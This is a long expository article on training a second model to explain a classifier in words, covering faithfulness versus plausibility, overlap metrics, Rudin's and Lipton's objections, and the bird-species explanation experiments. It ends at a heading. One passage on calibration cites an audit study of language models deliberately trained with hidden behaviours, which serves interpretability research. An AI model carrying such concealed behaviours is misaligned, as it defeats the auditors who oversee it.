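# Models trained to explain a classifier in words, and the objection that they add a second black box

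## How a second model is trained to explain a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as a photograph to a bird species or a pair of sentences to "contradiction". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples and store what they learn in millions of numerical weights. Nobody can tell from those weights why a photograph received its label. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to solve this problem by training a second model, the explainer, to take the decision of the classifier, or explained model, and write a reason for it in an ordinary sentence. This is called a free-text explanation, as opposed to one that highlights words or regions of an image.

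An early example is the system in *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016). Given a photograph of a water bird, it produced the label "western grebe", followed by the word "because" and a reason: the bird "has a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye". That sentence could have drawn on the photograph, the label, the human-written bird descriptions used to train the text generator, or the classifier's own computation. The label could be enough because a program that has learned what western grebes generally look like can mention the red eye without any photograph. Hendricks and colleagues built such a program for comparison, and it gave every bird of a species the same sentence. The system's sentence is an account of the classifier only if it comes from the classifier's computation.

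### What passes between the two models

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers, called activations. The grebe explainer received 8,192 activations for each photograph, from the layer just before the classifier's final scores. Activations are the most direct access an explainer gets to the workings of the model it explains. But activations with enough information to tell 200 bird species apart also have enough to describe the bird, so an explainer can use them as it would a picture, without using them as evidence of how the classifier works.

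Some networks also compute an attention map, a set of weights that says how much the network draws on each part of its input. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, divided each image into a grid of 14 by 14 regions. If region *i* has activations *x<sub>i</sub>* and weight *α<sub>i</sub>*, and the weights add up to 1, the network passes on the weighted sum

$$y=\sum_i \alpha_i x_i ,$$

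so a region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to what follows. Laid over the image as a heat map, the weights show a viewer where the contributions came from. Whether that amounts to an explanation is in dispute. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, treat the highlighted regions as the ones that can have affected the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point to later work that casts doubt on reading attention weights this way.

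The explainer is a text generator that writes one word at a time. At each step, it uses the words so far and the information it has received about the input and the label to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary. It picks a word, adds it to the sentence and repeats until it produces a marker that ends the sentence.

### Three ways to attach the explainer

In the simplest arrangement, researchers train the classifier first, freeze it (hold its weights fixed) and then train an explainer on its output. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) do this in *WeNLEX* for a network that reads chest X-rays. For each diagnosis the classifier predicts, their explainer writes one sentence, using the classifier's activations for the image, its full list of predictions and the name of the diagnosis to explain. This suits anyone who already has a working classifier, because its labels don't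 change. But Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) observe in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that the classifier does not depend on the explainer at all, so nothing guarantees that the sentence reflects how the classifier reached its label.

In joint training, the two models learn together, usually on top of shared layers. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) trains a classifier to label pairs of sentences by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier and the text generator both start from the same vector of features, computed from the two sentences. The generator also receives a label as the first word of its text, which is the correct label during training and the classifier's predicted label afterwards. Because errors in the explanation also adjust the shared layers, joint training produces a different classifier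 than training the classifier alone would.

One can also put the explanation before the label. In a second experiment Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write an explanation from the two sentences, with no label to go on, and a separate network to produce a label from the explanation alone. This works on their data because the wording of a reason nearly always gives away the label it supports: given nothing but the explanations that people had written, a network recovered the right label 96.83% of the time. (Label leakage, the name for this property, becomes a nuisance when one wants to test explanations.)

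Because the label can depend only on the explanation's text, some researchers call this design faithful by construction. Lyu and colleagues doubt this, because the second network must use the text but may respond to a phrase such as "X implies Y", which often accompanies entailment, rather than to what the sentence asserts. Designs that also give the second network the original input are weaker still, because it can then ignore the explanation. In both designs, most of the decision is made earlier, in whatever process led the explainer to write that particular sentence.

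Researchers classify these systems in different ways. Lyu and colleagues place the grebe system among models that predict first and explain afterwards, because they sort by which output feeds into which. Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sort by when the training happens and place it under joint training. A system can fit both categories, as the label-first version of *e-SNLI* does.

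### What the training rewards

Training a network means adjusting its weights to make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, write the loss for joint training in a general form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(y_n,y'_n)+\mathcal{L}(e_n,e'_n)\Big]$$

Here *θ* stands for all the weights of both models and *N* for the number of training examples. The first term measures how well the classifier's output *y'<sub>n</sub>* matches the correct label *y<sub>n</sub>*, and the second measures how closely the generated explanation *e'<sub>n</sub>* matches a reference explanation *e<sub>n</sub>*. The number *α* sets how much accuracy counts relative to explanation. Camburu and colleagues weight the label loss by *α* and the explanation loss by 1 − *α*. They needed a weight because the explanation loss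 adds up over every word and would otherwise outweigh the label loss. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the most accurate labels. If the classifier is frozen, the label term drops out.

The reference explanation, or explanation label, is normally a sentence that a person wrote about that example. The usual penalty for departing from it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}=-\sum_{t}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},c),$$

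where *w<sub>t</sub>* is the *t*-th word of the person's sentence and *c* is everything the explainer received about the input and the label. Suppose the person wrote "red eye". An explainer that gave "red" a probability of one half at that point pays a penalty of about 0.7; one that gave it a probability of one in a hundred pays 4.6. Now suppose the classifier had in fact responded to the water around the bird. The penalties do not change at all, and an explainer that leaned towards "water" would pay more for its honesty. The activations enter the formula only through *c*, as material for guessing a person's words.

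Rio-Torto and colleagues object that this kind of training assumes the classifier reasons as the annotators do. That assumption looks least plausible where the classifier is wrong, which is also where a developer would most like an explanation. Annotators write reasons for correct labels. To cover the mistakes, they would have to write new reasons for each combination of right and wrong predictions, then repeat this for the next classifier, because it would make different mistakes.

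### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Because the text discusses scripture" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation of one of its labels. "Because the header contains the word *Posting*" would be faithful, though a reader might well mistake it for an error.

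Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of a text generator trained on human explanations to show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They write that the generator's output tends to be plausible but comes with "no faithfulness guarantee". They also rule out asking people to judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They do not think strict faithfulness is attainable either, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That question is still hard to answer. After years of follow-up to *e-SNLI* and its successors, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds it unclear whether current measures capture faithfulness or only a model's consistency with itself.

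A rationalization justifies an output without drawing on how the model produced it, while an introspective explanation draws on the model's internal state. Hendricks and colleagues, who call rationalizations justifications, give "Because it has red eyes" as a justification for the label western grebe and "Because filter 2 has a high activation" as an introspective explanation (a filter is a small pattern detector inside the network). They chose to produce justifications because few users could do anything with a remark about filter 2. A rationalization can happen to be true, and an introspective explanation can describe the internal state incorrectly, so these terms do not correspond exactly to "plausible" and "faithful".

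The sentences used to train the second model are themselves largely rationalizations. Kim and colleagues, who wanted reasons for the behaviour of a network that drives a car, had people watch dashboard videos and say why the driver acted. They concede that these reasons are mostly rationalizations by an observer rather than the driver, and that no person can supply the network's real reasons.

Some systems try to work with few or no explanation labels. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) describes a system that picks out the ten units of an image classifier that most influenced a decision. It labels each unit with a short phrase for the pattern it detects and a position in the image, and a language model turns the list into a "because" sentence. In a test, people read the explanations and chose which units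 to switch off. Switching those units off changed the classifier's decision in 66% of cases, compared with 19% and 20% for explanations from two older systems. This is decent evidence that the explanations are linked to the classifier, although the phrases come from another network and are occasionally wrong.

The evidence for *WeNLEX* is more mixed. The method uses only five clinician-written sentences per diagnosis, as examples of style. To tie the text to the classifier, it turns each generated explanation back into an image, runs that image through the same classifier, and penalises any difference from the original activations and prediction. With these penalties, its score for mentioning the clinical evidence that the classifier had predicted rose from 7.6 to 9.4 out of 100. Rio-Torto and colleagues also blanked out the part of the X-ray that each explanation described, to see whether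 the classifier's decision changed. The decision changed in 91.95% of cases without the penalties and 91.48% with them, compared with 97.63% for an explainer trained in the ordinary way on human sentences, with its own classifier. All three scores are above 90%, so we can probably learn little about any of the explainers from this test.

### Overlap scores

Most papers in this field report how closely the generated text matches the reference text, using automatic measures from neighbouring tasks. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the runs of one to four words that the two texts share. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and takes word order into account. CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset, so "red eye" counts for more than "this bird". These measures work fairly well for plain image descriptions. *CIDEr* (2014), which introduced the third measure,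 reports a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings on one collection of photographs.

Explanations are harder to score, because two good ones may have no content in common. *e-ViL* (Kayser and colleagues, 2021) gives the question "Is the girl happy?" with the answer "yes". Her big smile and the fact that her team has just scored are both good reasons, but a measure that compares one with the other would give a very low score. Across 3,566 generated explanations, none of the ten measures tested in the paper correlated above 0.293 with human ratings. Automatic measures can also give high scores to wrong explanations. Camburu and colleagues' explainer reached a BLEU score of 22.40 out of 100, almost the same as the 22.51 that people's explanations of the same pair scored against each other. But when the researchers read the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, they found that 34.68% of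 those given with a correct label were correct.

An overlap score compares the generated text with the human one and does not use the classifier as an input. A high score therefore shows that the text resembles what people wrote, but not whether it is faithful to the classifier. A better measure of resemblance would have the same limitation.

Training the usual kind of explainer requires people to write an explanation for each example, in addition to the labels already needed for the classifier. The explainer is also a second neural network that nobody can interpret, so someone who wanted to know why the classifier produced its label may now also have to ask why the explainer produced its explanation.

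## The objection that one opaque model cannot explain another

If nobody can understand how either the classifier or the explainer works, it is fair to doubt that adding the explainer has helped. Lipton (2016) raised this doubt in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, using the example of a program that learned to choose actions that earn a high score. Researchers trained a second model on explanations from human players to turn the program's internal state into a verbal account of its strategy. Lipton writes that such explanations "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear".

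Lipton also warns that developers who tune explanations until people are satisfied may, on purpose or not, produce misleading ones. People already mislead each other this way. Lipton cites reports that college admissions officials credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality", when these words often hid racial or gender discrimination.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and wants developers to give up explainers for decisions such as bail and diagnosis. The argument has to be adapted to explainers that use words, because by "explanation" Rudin means a second model that copies the black box's predictions. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, since a completely faithful copy could replace the original. A copy can also match the predictions while using different features. Suppose a model predicts from age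 and criminal history whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a copy that used race could match the predictions fairly well. It would then explain a prediction with "because they are black", although the original model never used race.

The claim that explanations must be wrong doesn't apply well to free text, because a sentence can leave out nearly everything about a classifier and still be true. The race example applies fully, and arguably with more force to text generators than to Rudin's copies, because text generators make no predictions of their own to compare with the classifier's.

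A separate complaint is that nobody can inspect the explainer's mistakes. Rudin remarks that a developer with a flawed black box and an explanation model has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. Explanation models that copy a classifier are often readable. Ras and colleagues describe this copying, called distillation, as producing a "white-box" model that is itself easy to explain. A developer can read through its rules and find the one about race. But if a text generator writes "hazy area in the left lung" about a clear lung, the developer can't tell from its weights whether it misused the activations, relied on the label or repeated a common phrase.

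Extending the objection leads to a regress. If a model that nobody can read needs an explainer, and the explainer is also such a model, then it needs an explainer too, and so on without end. This differs from the complaint about unfaithful text, because the regress would arise even if the explainer were always right. The regress depends on the premise that one may not rely on a model's output without knowing how the model produced it. People don't hold one another to that standard, and Lipton observes that the processes by which humans decide and those by which they explain may well be distinct. But anyone who drops the premise needs another reason to rely on the explainer.

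### Identical outputs, identical explanations

The complaint about unfaithful text has a much stronger version. Suppose an explainer *E* receives only the input *x* and the predicted label. Take two classifiers, *f* and *g*, that give the same label to every image in some collection. Then for every image in it

$$E(x,f(x))=E(x,g(x)).$$

(If the explainer picks its words at random, the probabilities are equal.) Suppose *f* and *g* reach their labels in different ways. Since the explainer treats both classifiers the same way, it is either wrong about at least one of them or too vague to distinguish them. Training a separate explainer for each classifier does not help, because the training examples, each consisting of an image, a label and a human sentence, are the same for both. Only chance in the training can make the two explainers differ.

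Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 of them from patients with pneumonia. Those patients are too ill to leave their beds, so staff use a portable machine that prints a tag in the corner of the film. The other 500 films have no tag. Classifier A measures haziness in the lung, while classifier B responds only to the tag. Both label all 1,000 films correctly. Radiologists have written a reason for each label, and for the pneumonia films they mention haze in the lung 400 times and fluid at its base 100 times. An explainer trained on these sentences will usually write "because there is haze in the lung" for the pneumonia films, whichever classifier it is explaining. That reason is true of A and false of B. The hospital might discover this only when B misses pneumonia in a patient well enough to walk to the ordinary machine. Rudin mentions a real network that picked up the word "portable"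 in X-ray images.

Access to activations seems to solve the problem, since A and B have different ones and the equation above no longer applies. The explainer could now write a different sentence for each. Whether it learns to do so depends on the loss. Suppose it receives only B's activations, which record whether the film has a tag. Every tagged film in the training data comes with a sentence about haze or fluid. Treating each reason as a single choice, the explainer gets the lowest average penalty by giving haze a probability of 0.8 and fluid 0.2:

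$$-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 0.50 .$$

If the explainer moved half of that probability to "because there is a tag", the penalty would rise to about 1.19. So the explainer learns to translate B's signal for a tag into words about haze. Its explanation depends on B's internal state but describes B incorrectly.

An explainer that also receives the image has even less reason to report on the classifier. A frozen classifier computes its activations *z* from the image *x*, so anyone with the image has, in principle, all the information in the activations. Write *H*(*e* | *x*, *y*) for the average uncertainty about the human sentence *e* that remains for someone who has the image and the label *y*. This is the lowest average loss that any explainer can reach with that information, and since *z* is a function of *x*,

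$$H(e\mid x,y,z)=H(e\mid x,y).$$

A perfect learner would therefore gain nothing from the activations. Real explainers do gain from them, because they don't have to extract the same features from the image themselves, but this makes them better at describing X-rays, not necessarily at describing the classifier. This doesn't prove that a given explainer is unfaithful. Its sentences may be quite accurate for a classifier like A, whose features are the ones radiologists write about. But the loss can be just as low for B, so distinguishing the two cases requires evidence other than the loss.

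### Calibrating the explainer

One reply is that people rely on instruments they do not understand. A nurse can trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, because somebody has checked it against known temperatures. Researchers could come to trust an explainer in the same way, by checking that it gives the right answers in cases where they already know them. This would also end the regress, because they would check its explanations against known facts instead of using another explainer.

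Researchers can test an explainer against a known answer by planting a mechanism in the classifier. They could train an X-ray classifier on films where only pneumonia patients have a tag, confirm that the classifier depends on the tag, and see whether the explainer mentions it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a similar design with language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They took models that had been deliberately given hidden behaviours through extra training, and found that examining individual neurons (units that each compute one activation) helped an auditor find those behaviours. They were testing a way of inspecting networks, but the same design would work for a text explainer.

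Calibration also requires test cases where there is nothing to find. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard statistical analysis identified brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues describe similar results in AI, where several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. For the X-ray explainer, an obvious alternative is that it would write equally good sentences about an untrained classifier, because it is describing the X-rays rather than the classifier.

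The hardest requirement to meet is that the test cases resemble the cases of interest. A thermometer that is right at 36 and 40 degrees is probably right at 38. We can be much less sure that an explainer that finds a planted hospital tag will also find a shortcut nobody has thought of, and researchers can only plant shortcuts they have thought of. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) raises a related worry about language models in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Researchers study these models' internals partly to anticipate bad behaviour in unexpected situations, so a lot depends on which prompts they tried. A calibrated explainer is therefore trustworthy only for a certain range of classifiers and mistakes, and someone has to check it again when the classifier changes.

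### Intervening on the classifier

A researcher can also check what the explainer wrote without knowing how it works. If the explanation mentions haze in the lung, the researcher can edit out the haze and see whether the classifier's label changes. In the invented example, removing the haze changes A's label but not B's, and removing the tag changes B's but not A's. The two classifiers agreed on all 1,000 original films but disagree on the edited ones. Used this way, the explainer supplies guesses to test, so its opacity matters little.

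The sentence has to name something a researcher can change, which "consistent with pneumonia" does not. The researcher should also change nothing else. If the researcher puts a black square over the lung, the label may change merely because the classifier's training data had no black squares. Putting squares of the same size elsewhere on the film would help rule this out.

Even a clean edit can mislead when the classifier can reach the same label from another feature. Imagine a classifier C that reports pneumonia if a film has either haze or a tag. On a film with both, removing one leaves the label unchanged, although C responds to both. Real networks have a lot of this redundancy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So an unchanged label does not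 refute an explanation. The researcher would have to remove several features together, and the explanation may not identify them.

Editing inputs also has a limit, because two classifiers might give the same label to every possible image and still compute it differently. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene inside the networks, for example by switching off units, as Wojciechowski and colleagues did.

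Each of these tests checks one claim about one input. Nobody will run them on every sentence an explainer writes, so researchers test a sample and assume the rest are similar. As in calibration, the sample has to resemble the cases of interest. Simulatability tests, which measure how well an observer can predict the model's output from the explanation, also depend on the sample.

### Justifications for users

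Perhaps the text does not need to describe the mechanism. Hendricks and colleagues chose to write justifications instead of introspective explanations, and Lipton agrees that an interpretation can be informative without showing how a model works internally. For instance, a diagnosis model might point a doctor to similar past cases. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student who asks an advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor only names a conference, the student cannot combine the advisor's knowledge with their own.

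On this view, the sentence about haze could help a radiologist even when it comes with classifier B's label, because the haze is there and the radiologist can look at it and disagree. This requires that the sentence be true of the film and that the radiologist read it as describing the film, not the classifier. Lipton would also ask that papers offering such explanations state a clear objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. Here the evidence might be that radiologists make better diagnoses with the sentences than with the labels alone.

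I find no fault with the reply as far as it goes, but it abandons many of the people who want explanations.

An engineer deciding whether B will work at another hospital needs to know about the tag, and a true sentence about haze would mislead them. It would also mislead people who want to challenge a decision. Lipton argues that when people have a legal right to an explanation, it should rest on claims they can disprove and include a way to change the decision if they do. A patient who proved that there was no haze would not change B's label. The word "because" makes the misunderstanding more likely. Rudin suggests calling the copies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and justifications would benefit from a more modest name too.

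### Doing without the second model

Rudin proposes using a model that people can read. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors, to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. A program called CORELS found a short list of rules that predicts arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. The list is the whole model, so it needs no explainer, and its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

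Rudin suspects that simple, accurate models exist in many domains. A limited dataset usually allows many different models that are about equally accurate, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. The best evidence for this comes from tables with meaningful columns, such as age and prior offences.

Rudin describes an image-classifying network that stores parts of training pictures, such as the head of a blue jay, as prototypes. It scores how closely parts of a new picture resemble each prototype, then adds up the weighted scores to choose a bird species. Its explanation, that this throat resembles that throat, is a step in the computation, and such networks have been roughly as accurate as the ones they were built from. But the similarity scores still depend on the network's ordinary layers, so nobody can easily tell why two throats count as similar. Lipton doubts that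 any type of model is inherently readable, since a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

The other alternative is to study the network directly. Many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons, which seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory was that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead.

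In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argued that the field had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90% have one main job and only 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job, and the reception was mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

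In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They present this as a reason to study the model itself and not "a learned proxy". In other models, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

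Putting a neuron's role into words does bring back the second model, though. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write the descriptions, then tested them in ways that resemble calibration and intervention. Using a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, although the comparison was with random text, which made the task fairly easy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. That is much better evidence than a high overlap score. Descriptions can still miss what matters. Shone and Dunlap show a neuron that contributes the word "John" when a model has to name either the fourth Gospel's author or a password cracker called John the Ripper, but an automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention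 John.

There are also a great many neurons to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, even if every description is correct. Someone would have to select or condense them, probably with another model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which instead train a model to describe activations in words from the start.

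## Bird species: reasons written to fit the predicted class

As far as Hendricks and colleagues knew, their system was the first in which a deep network justified an image label in sentences. They wanted each sentence to describe the particular photograph and to mention features that set the species apart. "A large bird with a white neck and black back" fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross, but the grebe's red eye helps to tell them apart.

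Neither aim concerns how the classifier works. Hendricks and colleagues chose to write justifications for non-experts and left explaining the internal mechanism to future models. They expected non-experts to trust a system more if it could justify its labels. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also states that its justifications give evidence for a decision "without necessarily reflecting a neural network decision process".

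### Descriptions used as reasons

The photographs came from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 species. Reed, Akata and colleagues had already collected ten sentences for each picture for *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions* (2016), to train networks that match images with text. They asked online workers to describe the bird's appearance in at least ten words, and gave them a labelled diagram so that non-experts could use words such as "tarsus". They did not tell the workers the species, and asked them not to name it or describe the background or what the bird was doing.

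A worker who mentioned a red eye was describing the bird, not giving a reason for calling it a grebe, and may not have known that it was one. The system takes the word "because" from a template and adds the explainer's text to it. Later projects paid people to write reasons, but Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge that they had only descriptions.

The instruction to ignore the background matters because classifiers trained on these photographs use it. In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on CUB and tested them on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes the CUB birds onto other scenes. One classifier's accuracy fell from 88.00% to 65.96%. The same kind of network reached 85.69% when they trained and tested it on birds with the background blacked out, so the bird alone contains nearly all the information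 needed. Some of the drop probably comes from the pasting itself, since the network trained without backgrounds also lost more than five points on the pasted birds. Hendricks and colleagues explained an older network, but it learned from the same photographs. If it recognised grebes partly by the water around them, the explainer had few sentences that could have taught it to mention water.

### Rewarding sentences that identify the species

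The classifier being explained was correct about 84% of the time. The explainer consists of two LSTMs, networks that process a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward. The first takes the previous word and passes its output to the second, which also takes the classifier's activations and the species and computes probabilities for the next word.

Hendricks and colleagues first trained a language model on the bird sentences, then averaged its internal state over the sentences about each species. The explainer receives this average as the species label instead of a bare name, so the label includes a summary of how people describe such birds.

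Part of the training uses the ordinary penalty for departing from a sentence a person wrote. Hendricks and colleagues call this penalty the relevance loss, *L<sub>R</sub>*. It scores one word at a time, but it takes the whole sentence to identify a species. Many birds are black and several have red eyes, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird.

Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for whole sentences. They trained another network to guess the species from a human sentence alone and then froze it. When the explainer writes a sentence *w̃*, its reward is the probability that this sentence classifier gives to the correct species *C*: *R<sub>D</sub>*(*w̃*) = *p*(*C* | *w̃*). Training minimises

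$$L_R-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w\sim p(w\mid I,C)}\big[R_D(\tilde w)\big],$$

where *I* is the image, *λ* sets the weight of the reward and the expectation runs over all the sentences the explainer might write.

Ordinary training can't handle the reward term. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed very slightly, but the explainer has to pick actual words before the sentence classifier can process them. Suppose the explainer gives "red" a probability of 0.30 and "black" 0.70, and draws "red". A slight change in a weight might raise 0.30 to 0.31, but the word would still be "red" and the reward would be the same, so the calculation can't show which way to adjust the weights to increase the reward.

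REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning (training by reward), gets around this by adjusting how likely the sentence is. The expected reward is the sum of *p*(*w̃*)*R<sub>D</sub>*(*w̃*) over all possible sentences. Only *p* depends on the explainer's weights *W*, and the gradient of *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*, so

$$\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}[R_D(\tilde w)]=\sum_{\tilde w}R_D(\tilde w)\,\nabla_W\,p(\tilde w)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_D(\tilde w)\,\nabla_W\log p(\tilde w)\big].$$

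Training estimates the right-hand side by drawing a sentence, computing its reward and making the sentence more likely in proportion to that reward. A sentence with a reward of 0.6 gets twelve times the weight of one with 0.05. Over many draws, sentences that reveal the species become more common.

Neither the penalty nor the reward includes the bird classifier's decision or measures what the classifier relied on. During training, *C* is the correct species, and the reward comes from a network whose only input is text.

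### Five versions of the explainer

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full model with four reduced versions. Besides overlap scores, they report a class rank. For each generated sentence, they ranked all 200 species by how similar their human sentences were to it. The class rank is the position of the correct species, with 1 as the best. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five versions' sentences for 91 random photographs by how well they explained the species.

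| Version | METEOR | CIDEr | Class rank (lower is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 27.9 | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Image only | 27.7 | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Image and label, no reward | 28.1 | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Image and reward, no label | 28.8 | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Full model | 29.2 | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full model did best on every measure, but the bird watchers ranked the label-only version second, although it never sees the photograph. (The paper's text puts the image-only version second, but its table puts it fourth.) Among the five versions, the full model's average rank was only 0.14 of a place better than the label-only version's, a gap that random rankings of 91 photographs would quite often produce. So there is little evidence that looking at the photograph made the explanations better in the bird watchers'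 judgment. They also could not have noticed an unfaithful explanation, because they were judging what distinguishes a species, not what the classifier had used.

The sentence classifier identified the right species for 22% of human sentences it had not seen before, compared with 0.5% expected from guessing. It did so for 22.32% of sentences generated by the image-only version and 59.13% of those generated by the full model.

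One reason for the gap is that the workers didn't know the species and often wrote something like "a white bird with grey wings", while the explainer received the label and could mention a distinguishing feature. Another is that the explainer was trained with rewards from this same sentence classifier, so it had learned which phrases the classifier responds to, whether or not a person would find them informative. Hendricks and colleagues call the measure unfair for this reason and rely on class rank instead. There is also label leakage, since an explainer that receives the label can reveal it through its choice of words.

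Networks can get more from a text than people do. In *Communication breakdown* (2022), Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues asked people and a neural network to use a caption to pick out one video frame from ten similar ones. With captions written by another network, the neural network chose correctly in 50.0% of cases and people in 12.8%, barely better than chance. The researchers had selected the frames so that the network would score exactly 50% with machine captions. With human captions, people scored 54.3% and the network 16.3%. But rewarding a text generator for distinctive text doesn't have to produce text that only networks understand. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023), captions from a model trained with such a reward helped people pick out the right image more than human captions did.

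The improvement in class rank suggests that some of the gain is real, since that measure does not use the sentence classifier. Less encouragingly, the bird watchers ranked the version with the reward but no label last. A better test would have been to give people the sentence without the photograph and ask them to name the species.

### Giving the explainer the wrong species

The most revealing experiment in the paper takes up one figure and a paragraph. Hendricks and colleagues took photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, and asked the explainer to justify each of the three labels for each photograph. These are the features it mentioned:

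| Photograph | Told "Baltimore oriole" | Told "cliff swallow" | Told "painted bunting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore oriole | black head, orange body, black wings and tail | black crown, black throat, white belly | red belly, green head, yellow throat |
| Cliff swallow | black head, small beak | black crown, brown wing, white breast | red belly, blue head |
| Painted bunting | orange bird, black head, small orange beak | black bird, red throat, white belly | red belly, green head, yellow throat |

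Within each row the photograph stays the same and only the label changes. When the swallow was labelled a painted bunting, the explainer described a red belly and a blue head. For the oriole with that label, it produced exactly the same sentence as for the real bunting. Hendricks and colleagues note that both explanations mention colours that are not in the pictures.

They also see signs that the explainer was using the image, because red and yellow are close to the oriole's yellow-orange. The table partly supports this, since the label "Baltimore oriole" produced the word "orange" for two of the birds but not for the swallow. So the explainer uses both the image and the label, but a label with strong associations can override what the photograph shows.

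This makes it hard to read the sentence as an account of the classifier. The researchers supplied the label "painted bunting", so there was no classifier decision to explain, yet the explainer wrote an equally confident sentence. Reaching this conclusion does not require understanding either network. Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, observe that the system describes why an image belongs to the predicted class instead of why the model thinks it does. When the label is wrong, the system's description of the image is also unreliable.

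A classifier that is right 84% of the time mislabels about one photograph in six. The explainer, which was trained only on correct labels, then generates a justification for the wrong label. If the text mentions a red belly and the bird has none, someone looking at the photograph may usefully start to doubt the label. But a reader who has only the text would have less reason to doubt the label than if the system had given no explanation.

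The test covers only three photographs, and Hendricks and colleagues don't report how often a wrong label leads to invented features. An imposed label also differs from a real mistake. When a classifier misclassifies a swallow as a bunting, its activations probably resemble those for a bunting, and whatever caused the error may be visible in the photograph. Testing what happens in those cases would require reading the sentences generated for photographs that the classifier got wrong.

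### Checking that the feature is visible

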